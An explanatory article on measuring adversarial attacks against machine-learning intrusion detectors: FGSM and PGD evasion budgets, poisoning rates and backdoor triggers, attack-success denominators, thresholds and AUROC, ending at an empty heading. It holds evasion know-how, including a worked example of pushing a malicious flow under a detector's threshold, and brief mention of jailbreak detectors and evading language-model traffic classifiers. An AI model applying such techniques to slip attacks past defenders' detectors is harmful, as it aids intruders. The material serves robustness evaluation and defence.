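# How the strength of adversarial perturbations relates to attack success on machine learning intrusion detectors

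## What is an attack on a machine learning intrusion detector, and what makes it stronger?

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Older systems compare traffic with a database of signatures, which are patterns of known malicious activity, so they miss attacks that nobody has catalogued. Machine learning detectors instead learn from recorded traffic. Some learn to distinguish malicious traffic from benign traffic, while others learn only what normal traffic looks like. Both kinds can in principle flag an attack that has no signature.

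Learning from data also makes a detector vulnerable to attack. An attacker can change malicious traffic until it falls on the benign side of the detector's learned boundary, or she can tamper with the training data. More tampering of either kind usually lets more attacks through, but how many more depends heavily on how one measures the tampering.

### From packets to an alert

Many detectors classify flows rather than single packets. A program creates each flow by summarizing the packets of one exchange between two machines as features such as duration, packet counts and byte counts. CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated benign and malicious traffic, has more than 80 features per flow. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained their detector on this dataset in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. Three of the dataset's features are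 enough for a small example.

Suppose someone is guessing passwords on a server, and one connection lasts two seconds. The record and the detector below are invented, but the feature names are real. "Fwd" marks the direction from the machine that opened the connection, and "IAT Tot" is the total time between successive packets. The scaled values range from 0 to 1 for every feature, so that no feature dominates merely because its unit is small.

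| Feature | Measured value | Scaled value | Weight in the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Duration | 2.0 seconds | 0.20 | −2 |
| Fwd Pkts/s | 40 packets per second | 0.80 | +6 |
| Fwd IAT Tot | 1.9 seconds | 0.19 | −3 |

The detector is a logistic regression, about the simplest model in use. It multiplies each scaled value by its weight, adds the results and subtracts a constant, here 3, which gives −0.40 + 4.80 − 0.57 − 3 = 0.83. A fixed S-shaped function converts this sum into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.70. The detector raises an alert when the score is above the decision threshold, which the operator has set at 0.5, so this flow triggers one. A neural network computes many layers of such sums between the record and the score, but the path from packets to features to score to alert is the same.

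### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) describes an attacker by her goal, her knowledge of the system and her capability to manipulate data. Evasion and poisoning attacks differ in the attacker's capability.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained detector unchanged and alters malicious traffic, or its features, so that the detector classifies it as benign. For example, the password guesser above might guess more slowly.

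A poisoning attack comes earlier and corrupts the training data so that the resulting detector makes errors the attacker wants. Detectors that model normal traffic are vulnerable because their operators keep retraining them on new traffic, and an attacker can send traffic while it is being collected. Some poisoning makes the detector less accurate overall. Other poisoning plants a backdoor trigger, a pattern in the training data that later makes the detector misclassify any input containing it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a backdoor attacker must be able to put the pattern into both the training data and the traffic she wants to get through.

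How much the attacker knows about the model varies independently of the factors above. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how its score responds to each feature. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be scores or just labels. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack avoids most or all of these queries. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to compute the altered input, and then tries that input on the real detector.

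Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an image classifier to withstand manipulation. It classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

Papers disagree about which setting an evaluation should use. *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) excludes white-box attacks as less realistic at the network level. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses them against neural networks, arguing that a model which withstands a white-box attack will necessarily resist weaker black-box ones. For a random forest, which decides by the vote of many decision trees, it uses a substitute model instead. The argument holds for the best possible white-box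 attack, but a particular white-box attack can fail where a black-box one succeeds. Some defences work by hiding the information that white-box attacks rely on, and Biggio and Roli (2017) describe in *Wild Patterns* how attackers evaded such defences by using smoother substitute models.

### Measuring the size of an evasion

The natural measure of an evasion attack's strength is the distance between the original record and the altered one, which can be calculated in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another measure is the number of features changed. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make under the chosen measure. Most work on intrusion detectors states ε in the L∞ norm and in the units of the scaled features, and ε has that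 meaning below unless otherwise noted.

The choice of norm can determine which of two attacks counts as stronger. In the password-guessing example, an attacker can get the record's score just under the threshold by shifting all three features by 0.08, each in the direction that lowers the score, or by cutting the packet rate alone by 0.14. The two changes are the same size in the L2 norm, about 0.14. In the L∞ norm, the single change is nearly twice as large as the spread-out one, but by the number of features changed, it is a third of the size. Both measures are valid, but L∞ suits an attacker who can change every feature slightly, while the feature count suits one who controls a single aspect of her traffic.

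The symbol ε also means different things in different papers. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) defines ε as the fraction of the way from the malicious flow to the average benign flow. At ε = 1, the attack has replaced every feature it is allowed to change with the benign average. An ε of 0.1 in that paper is therefore not comparable to an ε of 0.1 in the L∞ norm.

In image recognition, where most of this method comes from, the limit on the change keeps the altered picture looking the same to a person. Nobody looks at a flow record that way, so in network traffic the limit instead represents how far the attacker can alter her traffic and still have the attack work. That is harder to determine, and how ε converts to real seconds or packets needs separate treatment.

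### Spending the budget: FGSM and PGD

A budget only says how far the attack may move. It still needs a direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which finds one in a single calculation:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original record, x′ the altered one, y the true label and θ the model's parameters. J is the model's error on x, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives how quickly that error grows as each feature increases. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's values, moving every feature by exactly ε in the direction that increases the error.

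In the logistic regression above, the true label is "malicious", so the error grows as the score falls. The attack therefore changes each feature in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, which raises duration and total gap and lowers the packet rate. With ε = 0.1, the scaled record changes from (0.20, 0.80, 0.19) to (0.30, 0.70, 0.29). The sum becomes −0.60 + 4.20 − 0.87 − 3 = −0.27, the score drops from 0.70 to 0.43, and the detector raises no alert. With ε = 0.05, the score drops only to 0.57, and the detector still raises an alert.

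The absolute values of the weights add up to 11, so a budget of ε lowers the weighted sum by 11ε. The sum therefore crosses the threshold when ε is 0.83 divided by 11, or about 0.075. This is the record's minimum evasion budget, the smallest ε at which it can pass as benign. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the same L∞ limit does more damage.

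The direction of each change matters as much as its size. If the attacker moved each feature by 0.1 but chose up or down at random, only one of the eight possible outcomes would get this flow past the detector. Random changes mostly cancel out, while FGSM makes every change push the weighted sum in the same direction, so the effect grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n features and an average weight of size m, FGSM shifts the sum by εmn without moving any feature by more than ε. Weights tend to be smaller in models with more features, so the three-feature example does not scale up directly. Still, in their test, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the perturbed images at ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

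elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, carry the same formula over to intrusion detection, with 78 features and values of ε from 0 to 0.1. Theirs is a feature-space attack, as is the worked example: it edits the flow record directly and not the packets from which a program would compute it. Whether any real traffic would produce the edited record is a further question, and *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) warns that the assumption may fail in practice.

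A neural network's gradient can change direction from one point to the next, so one long step may overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the allowed range around the original record, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside it. Evaluators often run PGD several times from random starting points and keep the best result.

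Mądry and colleagues, who made PGD the usual benchmark attack, restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final errors clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated perturbations that cause larger errors and that such a search would miss.

PGD does no better than FGSM on the linear detector above, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. On a neural network, it can do much better with the same ε. An FGSM result is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve with that ε. This matters in practice because FGSM is still a standard baseline for testing intrusion detectors in 2026.

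### Measuring the size of a poisoning

For poisoning, the first measure of strength is the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker has corrupted. Researchers have studied widely different rates. Spelter and colleagues test backdoors at rates from 0.0005% to 1%. *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* assumes 5% to 15%. Biggio and colleagues test rates up to 50% on a detector that learns only normal traffic, and stop there because they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the data. In a training set of a million flows, the lowest of these rates would mean five corrupted flows and the highest would mean half a million.

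The 5% to 15% figures are shares of a stream of unlabelled flows that supplements the labelled training data, so they are not directly comparable with shares of a fully labelled set. Some poisoned samples can also do more damage than others. An attacker who can also set the labels has more options than one who can only contribute traffic for others to label. NIST notes that flipping labels alone, a crude method that needs no knowledge of the model, may require changing a large share of the data to degrade a detector's overall performance.

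A second measure of a backdoor's strength is the size of its trigger, which is the number of features in the pattern and how far their values lie from ordinary ones. Spelter and colleagues use triggers of one feature and of two. Trigger size resembles an evasion budget in that the attacker must later reproduce the pattern in live traffic. The poisoning rate has no counterpart in evasion because it measures access to somebody else's data.

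### The success curve

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked samples that the detector misclassifies as the attacker intended, normally counting only those it had classified correctly before. Plotting ASR against attack strength gives a success curve. Biggio and colleagues built their framework around this procedure of varying strength. The evaluator fixes the attacker's goal and knowledge, increases the attacker's capability step by step, and measures again each time. They plot the detector's performance, so their curve falls as the attack gets stronger, while a success curve rises. Biggio and Roli call the falling curve a security evaluation curve. The horizontal axis can be ε, the number of changed features, or the amount of poisoned data.

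The researchers' demonstration used spam filters that represented each email by which words it contained. They trained two types of linear model, a support vector machine and a logistic regression, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, which gave eight candidate filters. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000 in date order.

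The simulated spammer knew everything about the filter, including the weight of every word. She could insert words typical of legitimate mail or disguise words typical of spam, and she changed the words with the largest weights first. Each email had a maximum number of word changes, which is a limit on the number of features changed. The researchers measured how much spam a filter catches, averaged over the thresholds that block no more than 10% of legitimate mail.

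Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer who looked only at that result could have picked any of them. As the attacker changed more words, performance fell for all eight, but at very different rates, and the logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed clearly ahead of the rest. By 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter, the measure had reached zero, meaning that every spam email in the test got through.

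The no-attack figures alone would have given a designer no reason to prefer the filter that best withstood attack. A test at a single attack budget might not have helped either, because all eight filters look equally bad at 50 words, much as they look equally good at zero. They differ in how fast their performance falls between those two points. Two detectors' curves can also cross, so that the one that is more accurate without an attack is less accurate under attack. A test at a single budget then favours whichever detector is ahead at that budget.

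The same curve also shows the strength needed to reach a given success rate. When Spelter and colleagues search a detector for hidden triggers, they set a target success rate, such as 80% of malicious flows passing as benign, and look for the smallest change to a single feature that reaches it.

A success curve depends on both the detector and the attack, so a flat curve may be due more to the attack than to the detector. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 detector of malicious PDF files whose designers, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, tried to evade it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this low rate to the model's nonlinearity, but their strategy was suited to linear models. When they later attacked nonlinear PDF detectors with a gradient-based method, those detectors were also vulnerable.

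## How is attack success measured?

Papers use different denominators to compute the attack success rate. Some divide by the malicious samples that the detector caught before the attack, some by all malicious samples, and some by every sample the detector had classified correctly, including benign ones. The choice hardly matters if the detector catches nearly every unaltered attack, but it can reverse a ranking if the detector is weak.

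### One attack, several success rates

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues trained a neural network on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, and attacked it with PGD. At a decision threshold of 0.30, the network detected 4,788 of 4,937 records of denial-of-service attacks, which try to overload a server. PGD then changed the features that describe traffic volume by up to 0.1, and 3,895 of the detected records no longer triggered an alert. The ASR is therefore 3,895 divided by 4,788, or 81.35%.

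An operator may care more about how many attacks get through in total. If the 149 records the detector had already missed stay missed, the total is 4,044 out of 4,937, or 81.9%. That percentage is the false-negative rate, the share of malicious samples that raise no alert. Recall, the share that do raise one, is 100% minus this rate.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASR over initially detected records | 3,895 / 4,788 | 81.35% |
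| Newly missed records as a share of all malicious ones | 3,895 / 4,937 | 78.9% |
| False-negative rate after the attack | 4,044 / 4,937 | 81.9% |
| Drop in recall | 97.0% to 18.1% | 78.9 points |
| Drop in accuracy, 1 benign flow per malicious one | 3,895 / 9,874 | 39.4 points |
| Drop in accuracy, 99 benign flows per malicious one | 3,895 / 493,700 | 0.8 points |

The benign flows in the last two rows are invented, but they show why accuracy is a poor measure of evasion. Accuracy is the share of all samples, benign and malicious, that the detector classifies correctly. The attack doesn't change benign traffic, so accuracy falls less when the test set contains more benign flows. Most traffic in real networks is benign, so an attack could make the detector miss four fifths of the malicious flows it would otherwise catch and still lower accuracy by less than one percentage point.

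The false-negative rate follows from the ASR if one also knows the recall before the attack, written R here:

$$\text{FNR}_{\text{after}} = 1 - R\,(1 - \text{ASR})$$

The formula assumes that records missed before the attack stay missed. The two measures are nearly equal when R is close to 1, as they are above, but diverge when R is small. Suppose two detectors each face 1,000 malicious flows. The first catches 990 before the attack and misses 400 of those during it, so its ASR is 40% and it misses 41% of all the flows. The second catches only 100 before the attack and misses 20 of those during it, so its ASR is 20% but it misses 92% of all the flows. Judged by ASR alone, the second detector is twice as robust, although it missed 90% of the flows even before the attack.

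Dividing by initially detected samples still makes sense because it gives the attacker no credit for the detector's existing failures. *PhantomCall* (2026), on evading malware detectors, calls this the most common measure in that field. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), also on malware detectors, divides by all malware samples instead, so recall after the attack is 1 minus its evasion rate. Either figure is usable if the paper also gives the recall before the attack. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) does something similar, listing beside the ASR at each budget how much of the attack the detector had flagged before the adversary changed anything. In some cases the detector had flagged none of it, so an ASR over initially detected samples would be zero divided by zero.

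### What counts as a success

Some papers count any changed prediction as a success. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, perturbs up to 500 records from each class and divides the number that become misclassified by the number that were correct beforehand. Benign records are included, so a false alarm counts as much as a missed intrusion. If an attack hides 300 of 1,000 detected intrusions and also triggers alerts on 700 of 1,000 benign flows, the success rate by this measure is 50%, while the evasion rate is 30%. An attacker might want to flood analysts with false alarms, but that is a different goal from evading detection.

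A similar problem arises when a detector classifies attacks by type. *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises traffic from the classifiers that censors use, reports both an untargeted rate (the share of flows assigned to any wrong class) and a targeted rate (the share assigned to one chosen class). For an intrusion detector, only the targeted rate with "benign" as the target measures evasion, because a denial-of-service flow misclassified as a port scan still raises an alert.

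Success may also require more than fooling one classifier. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) requires the malware to pass as benign and to avoid being flagged by a second system that sends unusual samples to a human analyst. *NetGuise* counts a flow that breaks its protocol or traffic constraints as a failed evasion, whereas *PhantomCall* counts evasions first and reports separately how many of the altered programs still do what the original malware did. The same attack on the same detector can therefore have a lower headline success rate in a paper that applies such a check before counting evasions than in one that applies it afterwards.

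Finally, an average over flows can hide poor detection of rare attacks. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested detectors on CIC-IDS2017, another public traffic dataset, with 5,000 denial-of-service flows but only 32 web-attack flows in each test set. A small convolutional neural network detected 90.9% of altered flows under the most damaging adversarial attack with ε up to 0.2. Zaro measures ε on a standardised logarithmic scale, so these budgets are not comparable with those above. The figure fell to 84.7% when Zaro chose the most damaging adversarial attack separately for each of six families of malicious traffic and weighted the families equally. The network was least robust on botnet traffic and web attacks, which made up too few flows to affect the pooled figure much.

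### How the decision threshold changes the result

An evasion attack changes a flow's score, and the decision threshold determines whether that change counts as a success. The following ten malicious flows are invented:

| Flow | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
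| Score after | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Suppose that 8% of benign flows score above 0.3, 2% above 0.5 and 0.5% above 0.7. The operator's choice among these thresholds then gives three quite different results for the same attack:

| Decision threshold | FPR | Detected before | Evade after | ASR | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 3 of 10 |
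| 0.5 | 2% | 9 | 6 | 67% | 7 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 7 | 6 | 86% | 9 of 10 |

Raising the threshold cannot reduce the total number of missed flows, but it can reduce the ASR. At a threshold of 0.56, flow 9 escapes detection even without an attack, so the ASR excludes it. Five of the eight remaining flows evade detection under attack, so the ASR falls from 67% to 63%, although the detector misses the same seven flows as at 0.5.

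Published results show the same sensitivity. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector for adversarially altered inputs. Against one FGSM attack of fixed size, it caught 57.7% of altered inputs when its threshold was set for an FPR of 1%, 86.8% at 5%, and 95.4% at 10%. The share that got through therefore ranged from 42% to under 5%, depending on the threshold.

A detector that flags every flow has an attack success rate of zero at any budget, so it looks perfectly robust in a test made up only of attacks. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* therefore includes 15,000 unaltered benign flows along with 15,000 altered malicious ones at every attack strength. The false positive rate stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, and at 0.81% for the language model RoBERTa, so neither was catching altered attacks by flagging everything.

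RoBERTa did much worse when the researchers tested it on a second network, even without adversarial perturbation. It flagged 77.6% of benign flows. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of alerts that are correct), was 0.658. Half the flows in that test were malicious, so a program that flagged every flow would have scored slightly higher, at 0.667, though 0.658 might look mediocre but usable on its own.

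Precision alone is also a poor measure of evasion, because it is calculated only from alerts and a missed attack raises none. In the evasion test, XGBoost's recall fell from 99.9% to as low as 45.1% while its precision stayed near 99%.

Comparing detectors fairly requires setting them all to the same false positive rate (FPR). Zaro chooses each detector's threshold so that 1% of a separate set of benign flows score above it, without using the test data. Even 1% is a lot for a busy network, since a million benign flows would produce 10,000 false alerts. The actual FPR can also differ from the target. When Zaro trained on the earlier part of each traffic capture and tested on the later part, the FPR was between 1.4% and 1.6%. Papers should therefore report both their target and measured FPR.

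### Why AUROC can hide a failure

Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

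AUROC can be misleading because most of the area comes from thresholds nobody would use. If every malicious flow scores higher than 95% of benign flows but lower than the remaining 5%, the AUROC is a high 0.95. At an FPR of 1%, however, the threshold lies within that top 5% of benign flows, so the detector catches no attacks.

Zaro found that a model can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low FPR. He trained XGBoost without any port scans, which probe a machine for open services, and then tested it on them. The AUROC was 0.949, but the model detected only 10% of the scans at an FPR of 1%. An Isolation Forest, which learns only from benign traffic, had an AUROC of 0.883 on distributed denial-of-service attacks and a detection rate that rounds to zero. The attacks in both tests were unaltered and absent from the training data, but an evasion attack can also go undetected despite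 a high AUROC. The attacker only has to get her traffic below the alert threshold, and at a strict FPR, a flow can look more unusual than nearly all benign traffic without raising an alert.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same argument about detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safeguards. It cites earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that recommends reporting detection at low FPRs. AUROC is still useful for checking whether a detector's scores carry any information about attacks, but it gives little indication of how many attacks will get through.

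### Summarising a whole success curve

The simplest way to summarize a success curve is to report the ASR at a few fixed budgets. One of them should be zero, which also helps check the experiment. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, the results at zero strength exactly match the ordinary test results, so any change at higher strengths must come from the attack.

Attack success can also be summarized by the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The evaluator finds the minimum evasion budget of each malicious record and takes the median. If four records need budgets of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, and a fifth never evades, the median is 0.03. An average could not be calculated because the fifth record has no minimum budget. The median is easy to compare across detectors that use the same features and scaling, but it doesn't show how small a budget the easiest tenth of attacks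 require, and those attacks may be all that an intruder needs.

A search for the smallest perturbation budget that evades the detector may miss a smaller one that also works, so the measured minimum is an upper bound on the true minimum. An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.4 can still use any perturbation allowed at ε = 0.2, so the best possible success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. Measured success rates do sometimes fall, usually because an attack that must use its whole budget takes a larger step than it needs. An evaluator can correct for this by counting a record as evaded at a given budget if the attack worked at that budget or any smaller one.

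Results also depend on which attacks the evaluator tries. At ε = 0.5, Zaro's convolutional network detected 96.7% of malicious flows after random changes and 75.8% after PGD computed on a substitute model. White-box PGD cut detection to 22.0%, and SimBA, a black-box search that changes one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the score, cut it to 18.7%. An evaluator who ran only the substitute-model attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

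Zaro therefore reports the lowest detection rate over all the attacks he ran. A stricter measure counts a flow as evading detection if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack gets half the flows past the detector and another gets the other half past, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both gets every flow through. This measure still covers only the attacks tested.

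### The normalised area and its trap

A normalised area reduces the whole curve to one number. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, calculate it by joining the measured points with straight lines, taking the area underneath and dividing by the width of the range they tested:

$$\text{normalised area} = \frac{\sum_{k=2}^{m} (\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_{k-1})\,(s_{k-1} + s_k)}{2\,(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_1)}$$

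Any record that was initially classified correctly but becomes misclassified counts as a success. The tested budgets, in increasing order, are ε₁ to εₘ, and sₖ is the success rate at budget εₖ. The measure is the average success rate over the tested range.

Their PGD attack on a neural network succeeded on 21.1% of records at ε = 0.01, 54.9% at 0.05 and 74.6% at 0.1, averaged over four datasets. The success rates at the two ends of each interval average 38.0% for 0.01 to 0.05 and 64.75% for 0.05 to 0.1. Weighting these averages by the interval widths, 0.04 and 0.05, gives a mean success rate of 52.86% over the whole range.

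In the same study, FGSM succeeded on 63.7% of records at ε = 0.1, about 11 percentage points fewer than PGD, yet its area is larger, at 64.09%. This is because the researchers tested FGSM up to ε = 0.3 and PGD only up to 0.1. More than two thirds of FGSM's range lies above 0.1, where success rates are high, while PGD's average covers only small budgets. Dividing each area by the width of its range puts both on the same percentage scale, but it does not correct for the difference in the ranges tested.

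The areas can be compared fairly only over a range that both attacks share. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured both attacks after a repair step, which adjusts each altered record so that it again obeys known relations among its features. With repair, the published areas are 57.86% for FGSM and 44.99% for PGD. Cutting FGSM's curve off at 0.1 reduces its area to about 41%, which is less than PGD's.

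Areas also depend on the scale of the horizontal axis. Espindola and colleagues plotted budgets from 0.00001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic axis, where budgets below 0.01 take up three quarters of the width, compared with a tenth on a linear axis. If an attack succeeded only at large budgets, the same measurements would give a much larger area on the linear axis. A normalised area is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the range, the scale and the individual points.

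### How much the numbers can vary

Training a detector involves random choices, such as which flows go into the training set and what values a neural network starts from. A program's random seed fixes these choices, and repeating the experiment with different seeds shows how much they affect the result. Zaro used five seeds, and the 18.7% detection rate under SimBA is the average of results ranging from 7.1% to 31.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±12.7 points. With only one seed, he could have reported that as few as 68% or as many as 93% of malicious flows evaded detection.

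Espindola and colleagues tested one trained network and gave no confidence intervals. Treating their 4,788 records as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 points either side of their 81.35% ASR. That interval accounts only for the choice of records, and retraining the network might change the result much more. When they let PGD change timing features as well, its ASR was 80.85%, a difference of 24 records, which is too small to show that either version of the attack is stronger.

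A large test set can also provide less evidence than its size suggests if many of the altered flows are identical. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, the full-strength perturbation moves every malicious flow to the benign average, so all 15,000 altered flows are the same. XGBoost classified this record as benign and scored an F1 of 0, while RoBERTa classified it as malicious and scored 0.996. The paper excludes this result from its conclusions. Even at lower strengths, only about 8,350 of the 15,000 altered flows were distinct.

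The same caution applies to repeated runs of one model, which are not independent results. Zaro asked whether detectors that better withstand perturbation also catch more unfamiliar attacks. He ran four models with five seeds each, which produced 20 pairs of results. A test that treats these pairs as independent gives a p-value below 0.001 for the relationship (a small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern). When he compared only the four model averages, the p-value rose to 0.21, which is weak evidence of any relationship.

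## What does a perturbation budget mean in real traffic?

A budget of ε = 0.01 can allow more than a second of extra duration for a two-millisecond flow, or less than a tenth of a millisecond, depending on how the researchers scaled the features. Readers therefore can't convert a published ε into physical units without knowing the scaling and, usually, some statistics of the training data.

### Budgets measured against a range or a spread

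Min–max scaling gives every feature a value between 0 and 1. It subtracts the smallest value in the training data and divides by the range:

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Changing the scaled value z by ε changes the raw value x by ε times the feature's range. If durations run from 0 to 120 seconds, ε = 0.01 is 1.2 seconds. That is hardly noticeable in a 100-second flow, but it is 600 times the length of a two-millisecond flow. The range depends on the most extreme flow in the training set, so a single 20-minute flow would make the same ε equal to 12 seconds.

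Li, who uses this scaling, calculates that ε = 0.05 allows a change of several thousand bytes in a byte count with a range of about 100,000. For a flag, which can only be 0 or 1, it allows a change of 0.05, which gives a value that no real flag can take. Li considers budgets below 0.15 plausibly achievable for most flow statistics by changing how an application sends its traffic, and uses budgets of 0.30 to 0.50 to explore upper bounds. On the duration scale above, however, 0.15 is 18 seconds. Adding 18 seconds would hardly hinder someone downloading stolen files, but adding it to each two-millisecond probe in a sequential scan of 1,000 ports would lengthen the scan from two seconds to five hours.

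Standardisation subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so ε is measured in standard deviations. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* scales its features this way and tests budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. Its smallest budget is 1% of a standard deviation, which is easy to misread as 1% of the range. The paper's 30 features include each flow's timestamp in seconds. If those timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, an attacker able to change them could shift a flow's timestamp by about 14 minutes with ε = 0.01.

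### Budgets that multiply

Zaro takes a logarithm before standardising, which turns the budget into a multiplier. For a feature that is never negative, the logarithm is ln(1 + x), and σ is its standard deviation over the training data. Raising the standardised value by ε raises the logarithm by εσ:

$$\ln(1+x') = \ln(1+x) + \varepsilon\sigma \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1+x' = (1+x)\,e^{\varepsilon\sigma}$$

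Each feature has its own σ and so its own factor. Over the 42 features that Zaro's attacker can change, the median factor is 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. These medians correspond to a σ of about 3.2. The factor grows exponentially with ε, so equal steps in ε along a success curve represent increasingly large changes in seconds or bytes.

Zaro argues that budgets up to 0.2 are plausible because they at most roughly double a typical feature, which an attacker can do by changing her sending rate and packet sizes. He uses 0.5 only as a stress test. The variation between features weakens his argument somewhat. At ε = 0.2, the middle half of the features can grow by factors of up to 1.4 to 2.8, and a quarter can grow by more than that. At 0.5, a quarter can grow more than thirteenfold.

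The multiplier suits traffic better than a fixed addition because it allows small changes to short flows and large changes to long ones. It works less well near zero. With a factor of 1.9, a packet count of 0 becomes 0.9, which rounds to 1, even though multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0.

### Other scales of strength

Measuring a perturbation by the number of features it changes avoids the conversion problem. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) argues that, outside image recognition, this count best represents an attacker's abilities. Distances that combine bytes with seconds have no clear interpretation, and which features an attacker can change matters more than how far she could change all of them. However, the count ignores the size of each change, so adding a millisecond of duration counts the same as adding an hour.

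*Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) uses the L2 norm because a very large change to one feature could easily break the attack or produce invalid traffic. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so a larger change to one feature leaves less room for the others. If one feature changes by 0.10 under a budget of 0.3 and the attack changes five features in total, the other four can each change by about 0.14. If the attack changes 30 features, the other 29 can each change by only about 0.05. An L∞ budget of 0.3 would let all 30 change by 0.3 at once.

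Perturbation sizes given as percentages depend on the formula used to calculate them. *A Deep Learning Approach to Create DNS Amplification Attacks* (Mathews, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on a neural network that recognises DNS amplification, in which forged requests make servers flood a victim with large replies. An attack designed for images changed the packets by an average of 200% and succeeded 67.63% of the time. One designed for text, which inserts, deletes and swaps characters, changed them by 24.95% and succeeded every time.

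It would be wrong to conclude that larger changes work less well. The two attacks search in different ways, and the percentage divides each change by the average of the old and new values:

$$\frac{|p - p'|}{(p + p')/2}$$

The image attack consistently set features to zero. Any positive value that falls to zero scores 200%, the maximum for a non-negative feature, whether it started at 1 or at 1,000. A tenfold increase scores 164%. The features also included network addresses, which the researchers had replaced with index numbers, and a percentage change in an index number has no physical meaning.

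*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* defines ε as the fraction of the way an attack flow is moved toward the average benign flow, so the size of the change depends on where the flow starts. If benign flows last 10 seconds on average, an ε of 0.1 lengthens a two-millisecond attack flow by about one second and a nine-second one by 0.1 seconds. The attack can move 23 of the 29 features this way.

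Some researchers state strength directly as a change to the traffic, so no conversion is necessary. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (2020) multiplies the duration of the flows between infected machines and their controller. Making the flows five times as long got roughly 59% of the malicious ones past the detector, and larger factors got more past. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adds fixed amounts to the duration, the incoming and outgoing bytes and the number of packets. It applies nine step sizes to each of the 15 possible combinations of these four features. The second step adds 2 to each selected feature, so two extra seconds count the same as two extra bytes, although the seconds may be a much greater burden on the attacker.

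### The budget allowed and the change made

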